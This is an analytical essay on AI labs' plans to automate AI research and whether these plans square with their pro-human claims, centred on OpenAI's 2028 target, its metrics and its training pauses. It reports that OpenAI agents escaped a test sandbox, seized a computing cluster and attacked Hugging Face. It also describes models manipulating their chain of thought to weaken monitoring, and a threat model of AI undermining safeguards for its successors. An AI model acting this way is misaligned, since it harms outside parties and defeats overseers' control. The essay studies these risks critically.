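# AI labs' plans to automate AI research as a test of their pro-human claims

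## Automated AI research and the question it puts to pro-human claims

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop AI, including choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging results. This was mostly speculation for decades, but by late 2026 some of the companies with the most capable models openly state it as an aim. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic publishes figures on how much of the work of building its model Claude is already done by Claude. Microsoft AI, by contrast, refuses to pursue unbounded self-improvement.

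The same companies say that they build AI for people and will keep people in control of it. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, wrote on behalf of Microsoft AI that "humans matter more than AI". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes any move towards full automation conditional on the company's ability to preserve human control. Such promises are harder to keep for a process that could end with AI building AI than for a product that people use and then switch off, so automating AI research is a good test of them.

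### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability that anyone has reached. Really new ideas for such models arrive years apart. In between, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The aim is to get improvements into a core training run, the large computation that produces the model. Researchers at OpenAI have to think up an improvement, write tests that show whether it helps, write the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that worked. Failure at any step can hold up all the others.

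*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides this work into six phases and more than sixty tasks. The idea comes from O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy that economists use to track automation. O\*NET's entries are too coarse to show what happens inside an AI lab.

An invented example shows how the six phases fit together. Someone at a lab suspects that a model would make fewer arithmetic mistakes if it trained on more worked solutions. In the "decide" phase, the team settles whether this hunch deserves people and computer time that other projects could use. In "design", they plan an experiment, choosing how many worked solutions to use, what size of model to train and what to compare it with. In "build", they write the code and create the dataset. In "run", they train and test the model, which also takes a lot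 of upkeep, such as watching for trouble, restoring the run after a crash and keeping a large cluster of machines working. In "analyze", they check whether the mistakes became rarer and whether anything else got worse. In "communicate", they report the finding to colleagues, who then face a new decision, because a good result on a small model may not justify the expense of trying it on a large one.

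Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead: pre-training, where a model learns from a huge body of data; post-training, which shapes its behaviour; and inference, the running of the finished model. The group dropped the plan partly because a task like writing experiment code would fall under several stages. The six phases are also more useful for questions of control, since they show which parts of the research involve judgement.

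AI has taken on more of the work in some phases than in others. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large chunks under close direction, and a 4 means it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. The group admits that its ratings are quite subjective. OpenAI sorted the output of its own coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) between January and August 2026 into the same six phases. Use grew in every phase. Code for research and infrastructure dominated at the start of the year, technical help and the monitoring of runs then grew notably, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

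For that last figure, OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. A decision takes far fewer tokens than a program does, so a small share of the text could still have a lot of influence. But Anthropic reached a similar result using a different method. It found that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal.

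The pattern has a plausible explanation. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where a reliable check exists, such as a proof checker or a test suite, and worst where a model has to assess itself. No such check exists for choosing what to study. So "decide" is likely to be the last phase a company could hand over to AI, and it is also the phase through which people steer the rest.

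### Three things that share one name

Companies and their critics often call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, meaning that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. The term once had a narrower meaning. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discussed RSI in 2008, he meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on, which is different from a lab full of AI researchers training a separate new model.

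The term RSI has since acquired several meanings. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, describe them in a note on METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities into improving models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth without people. The two researchers and their co-authors abandoned the term for technical purposes.

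Judging what companies promise requires distinguishing three arrangements. In the first, AI is a tool, and a researcher asks it for code, reads the code, and decides what to do next. In the second, AI does most of the work while people set the direction and judge the results, which is where Anthropic thinks it is probably heading. In the third, full recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI designs and develops its own successor without needing people. In a passage that Cunningham reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark similarly distinguishes "prosaic" RSI, a compounding speed-up of the labs' own productivity, from "maximalist" RSI, an AI that can design its successor alone. A company can therefore announce or deny RSI while describing the same way of working, depending on which definition it uses.

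Three milestones from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, also in Cunningham's collection, help mark the shift from one arrangement to the next. A field reaches adequacy when AI can first produce anything in it without people, even with great difficulty. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would make the field faster. Supremacy matters most for promises about control, because from then on every human check slows the work, and a company that keeps its people in the process has to be willing to accept the delay.

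However, the speed of AI research doesn't depend only on how autonomous it is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* models the feedback mathematically, using one term for how much today's AI raises later research productivity and another for the delay before that gain arrives. In this model, the loop can be tight even when people do a substantial part of the work, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous workflow can have a weak loop if its output keeps failing evaluation. A lab that says its researchers are still involved has therefore not said how fast its research is progressing.

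The phrase "human supervision" also doesn't settle much by itself. Chen and colleagues separate work in which a person reviews each change from work in which an automatic signal determines which changes are accepted, while people audit outcomes and decide what to deploy. Nearly all the papers they survey are of the second kind. In a closed loop, nobody reviews the changes. A company could move from reviewing every change to auditing only some without changing the wording of its public commitment to supervision.

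### Successionism and the pro-human position

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Such views present the replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable, according to Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay on why they spread. In *The future of AI*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton appeals to inevitability, suggesting that people view AI as the next big step in the development of the universe and embrace it with courage and pride. Others argue from value. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on the "worthy successor", where the organiser, Dan Faggella, asked the audience to suppose that consciousness and moral value are the rarest things in the universe. Faggella then asked why people shouldn't let AI carry them forward if it could take them much further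 than humans can.

It is hard to tell how much this matters inside the labs. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, and a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be okay if humans did not survive. But the attendees may not have agreed with the views presented there, and one researcher's opinion is not company policy. Vox also notes that most AI companies aim to align their systems with human values, which successionists think is wrong. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that the believers are few but hold positions of great influence. They also differ among themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* notes that some explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to the replacement of humanity as we know it.

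The opposing "pro-human" position holds that AI should serve people and stay under their control, and that humanity should decide its own future. According to *Should The Future Be Human? (2024)*, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at a birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to digital life, and Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human.

Not all defenders of the pro-human position need to believe that humans are the best beings possible. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* prefers a future of actual human descendants even if an AI successor would produce more welfare on some objective scale. Kulveit argues that nobody understands consciousness or value well enough to make an irreversible choice about them. Kulveit also argues that succession lacks legitimacy, because most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring it about are force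 and trickery. I find no answer to the legitimacy point in Sutton's or Faggella's case for succession.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* set out a programme for the pro-human position in March 2026. It says that humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, that powerful systems must have an off-switch, and that nobody should design AI that can "autonomously self-improve". In a poll for the declaration, 76% of respondents agreed with the last of these. The same question also covered self-replication, resistance to shutdown and control of weapons of mass destruction, so the figure is weak evidence of what people think about automated AI research alone.

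### Whether the goal is a fair test

A company can bring about a handover without believing in successionism. Whoever develops the next system chooses what it learns from, which behaviour to reward and which tests it must pass, and these choices are among the main ways people shape a system's aims. Under full RSI, the current model would make them. By this argument, a company that promises to keep people in control while working towards full RSI is working to give up much of that control.

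The danger is greatest if the model doing the research has picked up goals that nobody intended. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, warn that such a model could undermine the safeguards meant for its successors. They cite an incident in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The incident is an example of models escaping control during ordinary research, not of a model tampering with its successor. Anthropic describes a slower route, in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models becomes more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control.

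The argument is weaker against an arrangement in which AI does most of the work and people still choose the direction. Even then, the human role can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and an organisation in a hurry tends to relieve its bottlenecks, which here could mean less human review.

The reply is that supervised automation may be one of the better ways to keep people safe. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some evidence supports this. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of a measured performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. However, people had chosen the problem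 and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

If AI capabilities are going to grow anyway, alignment research at human speed may fall behind, and refusing AI's help would then be the reckless choice. This seems to me the strongest part of the reply. Its weak point is that the models whose reliability is in doubt would be doing the research on reliability, so the reply holds only if people can still judge the results.

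The hope of cures is a good reason to build capable AI for medicine, but a weaker reason to automate AI research. Anthropic expects an automated AI researcher's skills to carry over to the rest of science, which could bring treatments sooner. But Suleyman presents medical AI as a domain-specific goal, and cites a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases. Fist and Khan add that temporarily limiting the automation of AI research need not slow innovation overall, since talent and computing power could go into applied tools for other fields. Anthropic also concedes that no AI, however intelligent, can learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades.

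Whether a plan to automate AI research contradicts a company's pro-human claims therefore depends on the terms on which the company pursues it, not on the goal alone. Pro-human documents differ on which terms are acceptable. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace (2026)* came out of a July assembly described in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. It opposes fully automated RSI "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". A company that has those means could satisfy this condition and still break the March declaration's unconditional rule against autonomous self-improvement.

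### Limits, timing statements and branding

Companies' statements about those terms fall into three categories. A limit is a stated condition under which a company will not do something it could and otherwise would do. For example, a pharmacist keeps a limit by refusing to sell tablets that are in stock to a customer who can pay but has no prescription.

A timing statement concerns when or how fast a company will proceed, and doesn't change its aim. If a couple promise their neighbours not to fell an old oak until the nesting season ends, the promise helps the birds, but the couple still intend to fell the tree.

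Branding is wording that sets a company apart from its rivals but rules out nothing that it does or plans. For example, a removal firm can paint "We treat your furniture like our own" on its vans without changing how it handles furniture. Branding can still be sincere. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw in Anthropic's June report some marketing along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Talk of danger can also be branding, since it can advertise a product's power as well as warn about it.

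The categories can overlap. "Not until it is safe" is a statement about timing if the company expects to declare it safe soon, but it is close to a limit if the standard is demanding and someone else applies it. Five questions help distinguish the two.

1. What exactly does the company rule out? A refusal of full RSI leaves room to automate nearly everything short of it, and a promise of supervision may mean a person who reads every change or a person who looks in now and then.

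2. What triggers the rule, and who decides? Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If the company alone measures whether it has crossed its own line, it can also move the line.

3. Could the company have done the forbidden thing, and what did refraining cost? A pharmacist who has run out of the tablets shows no restraint by refusing to sell them. A late release, lost revenue or idle machines would be better evidence.

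4. Can outsiders check? Chen and colleagues note that practice inside frontier labs is visible only through what the labs publish. The researchers at METR credit the labs with releasing a lot of useful data in the first half of 2026, and still have a wish list of facts that the labs could release and have not.

5. Has the rule held when tested? The test comes when keeping the rule begins to hurt, for instance because a rival has pulled ahead or because the company's own new model has landed on the wrong side of the line. Many of these rules are young and may not have met such a day, in which case nobody yet knows whether they will hold.

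## OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. They wanted to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Altman admitted that "we may totally fail at this goal", but said the public ought to know about it because its potential impacts were large.

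The announcement came with a pro-human message. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that the two men said OpenAI no longer pictured its goal as an all-knowing intelligence and now wanted to make tools that help people shape the future. In the same session, Pachocki said that superintelligence, meaning systems smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions, might be less than a decade away. A system that runs research projects by itself is hard to describe as a "tool", and much of what OpenAI has written since tries to reconcile the two ideas.

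*Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reported that OpenAI also completed its corporate restructuring that day. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now governs a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and initially owned about 26% of it. The new structure makes it easier to raise money, and the research plan needs a great deal of it. Altman put the planned computing build-out at about $1.4 trillion. The timing doesn't show that one announcement caused the other. The restructuring also means that a charity formally oversees the company that set the 2028 date, which matters for who could cancel the plan.

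### Whether the bar moved

In October 2025 Pachocki wanted the intern to handle "end-to-end work packages" and reliably propose follow-on experiments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It now defined an intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

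These are different jobs. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model learns faster when it sees easy examples first. An intern that handles the whole process would take that question, set up the experiment, run it, read the results and propose the next one. An intern that meets the September definition could wait for someone to specify the experiment and ask for help halfway through, and it would no longer have to propose a follow-on experiment. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026), a company blog post from March, described the coming intern as one that would tackle specific research problems independently from end to end. That description is second-hand, but it suggests what outsiders, six months before the deadline, thought OpenAI had promised.

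So the standard probably dropped a little, though it is hard to be sure because the October criteria were spoken remarks with no pass mark. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) makes the sharper complaint that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade.

The description of the researcher also changed. In October 2025 it was a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", as quoted in Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, and it would go from forming hypotheses to writing up results with limited human supervision. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the words "autonomously" and "limited" and described a researcher "that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment.

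From a pro-human point of view, a lower bar is acceptable, because a company that promises an autonomous researcher and delivers a supervised one has done less of what worries people. The problem is that nobody can say today what OpenAI will have built if it announces success in March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that when Altman was asked in the livestream about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, he called the term overloaded and said the aim was to have a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means".

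### What OpenAI measured

The evidence for the intern comes from the September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which draws on the company's internal records. In mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. When OpenAI ranked researchers by their use of agents, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median had been zero in the first week of January, according to a Korean guide to the report, *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (Park, 2026).

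An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so one agent that runs around the clock counts as three workdays every day, whether or not it finds anything. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, an article for Fortune, makes the understandable but large mistake of describing the ratio of agent workdays to human research days as "more than three days of research output" for each human day. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that the figure measures running time, not discoveries, successful experiments or better models. The dollar figures value the computation at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, so they show neither what the work cost the company nor what it was worth. "Researcher" is used loosely here to include everyone in the research organisation, even managers and people who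 build infrastructure.

To measure success rates, OpenAI took a random 2% of conversations from January to July 2026, had an AI classifier judge whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. Success became more common in several of these groups, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

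There are two reasons to be careful with these rates. First, OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain, and in research those are often the interesting ones. A hunch about why a model behaves oddly can stay unsettled for months, unlike the question of whether code runs. Second, four to eight hours is about one working day, but the definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days. The report's text gives no success rate for tasks of that length, so the hardest part of the definition has the least published support.

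A second OpenAI report, *The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, gave newer numbers, which The Rundown AI summarises in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Between March and October, the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%. That is fast progress, though researchers also changed what they delegated, and some of the gain may come from their learning which tasks to hand over. A month after OpenAI declared the intern finished, agents still failed at about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they were given.

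The average success rate hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. An AI that can monitor a huge training run can't necessarily write the code for running the finished model, so a manager can't tell from a single success rate which jobs are safe to hand over.

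### Why activity runs ahead of progress

OpenAI warns in the September report that the overall pace of progress probably won't match these figures. Speeding up one part of a project doesn't shorten the rest, a limit long known in computing. A ten-week project might include six weeks of coding and running experiments and four weeks of choosing what to try, judging results and waiting for machines. If agents make the first part ten times faster, it shrinks to 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 4.6 weeks, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if agents did their part instantly, the other four weeks would remain, so the project could be at most 2.5 times faster.

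The slow part in this example includes high-level planning, which agents did very little of. Limited computing power also slows research. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the agents.

The November report contains a better clue to how useful agents are. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If that is the most they would give up, and a team's output is proportional to its size, then 60% of the team with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them. Agents would therefore multiply each person's output by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. This is a rough estimate, because the survey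 was hypothetical and people are poor judges of their own productivity. By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. Comparing the two figures gives some idea of how far running time can overstate usefulness.

Some less formal evidence points to a real change in how people work. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. This evidence is modest, but nobody produced it to impress, and it suggests that agents have removed a bottleneck.

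The origin of ideas matters most for the 2028 target, and researchers' accounts of it changed between two models. In interviews for the November report, they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pre-training. They also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". One had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. A handful of interviews can't establish a trend, but these give some reason to doubt that people will keep choosing the ideas by default.

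### The case that the target serves people

OpenAI gives three main reasons why people should want an automated AI researcher. Automated research can lower the cost of advanced intelligence, so more of the world can afford it. It can help solve alignment, since "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". And the resulting systems could secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents.

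The first reason is sound, but it isn't specific to the 2028 target, because agents that work under close direction also make models cheaper to develop. Someone who accepts it could stop after building the intern and still get much of the benefit.

The alignment argument is the most important one, but it holds only if automation speeds up safety research at least as much as capabilities research. It may not, because automation goes fastest where results are easy to check, and it is easier to tell whether a model has become better at programming than whether it has become more honest. OpenAI's September figures don't separate the two kinds of work, so they can't show which is speeding up more. A new employee who posted OpenAI's report on the forum LessWrong hoped safety organisations would be similarly open, so that people could make this comparison.

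*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), a separate essay that OpenAI published the same day, explains how hard it is to keep increasingly capable AI aligned. In the passages that Kahn quotes, Pachocki says the best reason to keep up the rapid training of much smarter models is that people will need them for defence.

Alongside these reasons, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get safely to aligned, full RSI, and that the benefits do not mean "that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It says it can't assume that safety will keep pace with capability, and it expects more capable systems to become harder to monitor. Yet the same report ends by calling progress toward aligned RSI important for the company's mission. These views are compatible, because OpenAI could want aligned RSI, not know a safe route to it, and refuse to hurry. But announcing a target month fits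 poorly with refusing to hurry. The date commits OpenAI to speed, and its reservations are about speed and safety, so the date and the reservations weaken each other.

### What "under human supervision" commits OpenAI to

The September description of the researcher includes the phrase "under human supervision." This rules out a system that works without people only if the phrase is meant as a limit on the target. It may instead describe only how the researcher is likely to work at first.

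The wording favours the weaker reading. OpenAI wants a researcher that *can* work under human supervision, and such a system might also work without it. OpenAI's description of what people do is similarly loose. It writes that "People still set our research priorities", and that they also judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. This is reassuring about September 2026, but with the word "still" OpenAI promises nothing about 2028, and it doesn't say anywhere in the report that people will keep making these decisions once an AI can make them well.

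In a line that Kahn quotes, Pachocki writes that the core challenge is to automate research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". This counts for more than a description of the present because it states an aim for the future. But being part of the process is a modest role, since even someone who only receives a weekly summary has it.

The amount of supervision per agent is already shrinking. At 5.7 agent-workdays for each researcher, a person who spent a full eight-hour day only checking agents could give each agent-workday about 84 minutes, down from about 155 minutes in August, when the ratio was 3.1. More than two thirds of researchers now average a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. These figures don't prove that the checking is poor, since some work needs little of it.

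OpenAI's measure of success is also in tension with human supervision. It rates a task that an agent finishes without intervention above one where a person had to step in, so people step in less as the target gets closer. Fewer corrections need not mean less control, since a good employee needs fewer each year and can still be told to stop. The number of interventions is therefore a bad measure of control. Control depends on whether people could notice a bad result and would have the power to reject it.

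One of the main tools for supervising AI models, monitoring their chain of thought (CoT), has weakened in the same year that the models became more capable. A chain of thought is the written reasoning that a model produces on the way to an answer. In October 2025 Pachocki presented chain-of-thought faithfulness as a central part of OpenAI's safety research. The idea was to leave parts of the reasoning free from training pressure, so that it would show more accurately how the model thinks. By September 2026 Pachocki was writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its chain of thought, and models can sometimes complete complex tasks without producing one.

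Even in mathematics, where checking is comparatively easy, results can need a lot of it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI made these corrections quickly, but most claims in AI research can't be tested with a proof checker, and a mistaken result can go into the next model before anyone finds it.

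### The charge of circularity

Kahn makes the most serious objection to OpenAI's case, which is that it is circular because it proposes to remedy the danger from powerful AI by building more powerful AI. Kahn also finds it somewhat contradictory that Pachocki wants to train much smarter models quickly yet endorses slowing down so that safety research can catch up.

If other companies or governments will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does, it is prudent to want good defences first. The defence argument becomes circular when the defensive system could itself be dangerous. A system that finds and fixes weaknesses in a power grid has to be trustworthy, and the argument assumes OpenAI can make it so, which is uncertain. The argument also supports building defensive tools more clearly than it supports building a system that does AI research in general.

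Pachocki's own essay also weakens the argument that others will automate AI research anyway. As paraphrased in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that shares the essay's title, Pachocki holds that people can steer progress in capabilities and have so far mostly steered it towards recursive self-improvement, along with automated alignment researchers. If that is right, the 2028 target is a choice by OpenAI and others like it, and OpenAI can't treat the automation of AI research as something outside its control.

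OpenAI responds that it will go only as fast as safety allows. Pachocki writes that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He calls for mandatory safety frameworks with outside auditors, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. This answers the charge of contradiction reasonably well, since a person can want defensive systems soon and still accept limits on how fast AI is developed. It does not resolve the circularity, because people would still have to judge the safety research that AI does, and Pachocki's own account of monitoring suggests that they are losing some of their means of doing so.

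### Five questions for the target

The target itself rules nothing out, because it is only an aim with a date. The restrictions are in the surrounding sentences, where OpenAI says it will respond to an unacceptable safety risk, if necessary by slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI doesn't rule out full recursive self-improvement. Its objection is that nobody yet knows how to get there safely, and that objection no longer applies once someone thinks they have found a way.

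The trigger is a finding by OpenAI that the risk is unacceptable. The September report doesn't specify how much loss of control over an automated researcher would be unacceptable, and it gives the nonprofit Foundation no part in the decision. It states that whether to proceed must also depend on "informed democratic choices". That would be a strong condition if a parliament or regulator had the power to block the work, but the report names none. One LessWrong reader called the opening lines about democratic governance an "applause light", a phrase that invites approval without committing anyone to anything. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI has published data that a democratic debate would need, though publishing it doesn't give the public a say in the decision.

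The target has not yet required OpenAI to give up anything. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI held back or failed. Altman has said that failure might well happen. To demonstrate restraint, the company would have to show that it had a working system and chose not to use it.

Outsiders can check some of this, and more than they could a year ago. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary, admits that they miss some use of the agents, and promises to keep publishing. It wants the law to require such disclosure from every company. Its June 2026 policy blueprint also proposes independent audits, while allowing companies to remove security-sensitive and proprietary information, as Park notes. Until such a law exists, OpenAI chooses what to measure and when to publish the results.

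Meeting its dates does not show whether OpenAI will keep to the conditions under pressure. OpenAI says it met the September 2026 date, which is evidence of ambition and competence, but its restraint can only be judged from occasions when continuing would have been easier than stopping. The first of these came in the summer of 2026, when the company paused part of its training after its models broke out of a test environment.

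## OpenAI's training pauses and its proposed ceiling on capability

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pachocki later wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but otherwise violated the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them.

OpenAI had promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and it says it "put this commitment into action" after the incident. It paused training again in September. In November its leaders went further and proposed that all the leading labs agree on a ceiling for how capable their models may become.

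### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. Agents learning to program run their code in containers, which are sealed-off software environments. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that supplied containers for training. It later restored the service with significant extra restrictions. The computing power used for RL fell sharply while research teams reworked their methods to fit the new environment.

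OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time it hardened its research environments, tested them with its own attacks to find remaining weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. However, Astra-class models still ran in RL experiments between 20 July and 6 August. Most of the computing power for those experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures, but OpenAI doesn't say what the rest was for. It also mentions no pause in pre-training, so work on stronger base models (models that have only been pre-trained) may have continued throughout.

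Preliminary evidence then emerged that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. From 7 August, researchers could run Astra only in research environments with higher security. According to Kahn, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated critical for cybersecurity, and the company began rolling it out in early September, about a month after the restrictions began.

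### Where Astra's computing power went

In the week after 7 August, the GPU allocation of Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while that of other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall. Together, these figures imply that the total allocation fell by about 2%.

Call Astra's allocation before the change A and everyone else's B. The rise in the other models' allocation was 0.172 × B, and it equalled 85% of Astra's loss, or 0.85 × 0.592 × A. So B was about 2.93 times A, which means that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the total. With 1,000 GPUs to start with, the change looks like this:

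| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The total fell by about 2%. Researchers who could no longer easily use Astra found other uses for the chips.

This may have succeeded as a security measure, since OpenAI wanted a model with dangerous skills to run only in secure places and had not said it aimed to slow its research. But it is a discouraging example of pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the figures as measuring what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. The restriction would presumably achieve less in a company that resented it.

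The 2% figure probably understates how much the research slowed, because experiments on a weaker model may be a poor substitute for those researchers had been running on Astra. The figures also cover a single week and only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed. But a lab can use much of what it learns from a weaker model, such as a more efficient training method, in its next strong one.

July's shutdown had a much larger effect on computing power than August's rules, probably because it hit a service that all the agents' training relied on. A pause limited to one model leaves the staff, the chips and the rest of the research programme free for other work. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how to use the computing power that a new control frees up. A rule could, for instance, reserve that power for safety tests, which is roughly what happened to most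 of Astra's share in late July.

### The September pause

OpenAI has published much less about its next pause. In an essay of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI paused because an AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off environment, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

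This pause seems to have been broader than July's, since it covered evaluation as well as training and was not described as limited to RL. But neither account of the essay gives the pause's length or quantifies its cost. A "real competitive cost" could mean a release delayed by a week or the loss of a large customer. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes OpenAI's chart of 22 November, which runs up to GPT-6.2 Astra and a further, unreleased internal model. Either the pause was fairly short or OpenAI had trained much of both models before it began.

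### Why monitoring became the condition

The November proposal would let labs pass the ceiling only once they could monitor their models better. Pachocki gives the reasons for this condition in *An Alien Mind*, which explains why OpenAI relies so heavily on monitoring its models' reasoning.

OpenAI uses two main methods to give a model good values, and Pachocki describes a weakness in each. It can reward good behaviour during RL, which works well on average but may fail in situations that the training didn't cover, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It can also choose pre-training data that makes the model think in a well-meaning way. But if OpenAI then trains that model heavily on very difficult goals, the model can learn motivated reasoning, reinterpreting its good principles to permit whatever reaches the goal. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when trained values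 will carry over to a new situation, so OpenAI has to check by observation, and its main approach has been to monitor the chain of thought.

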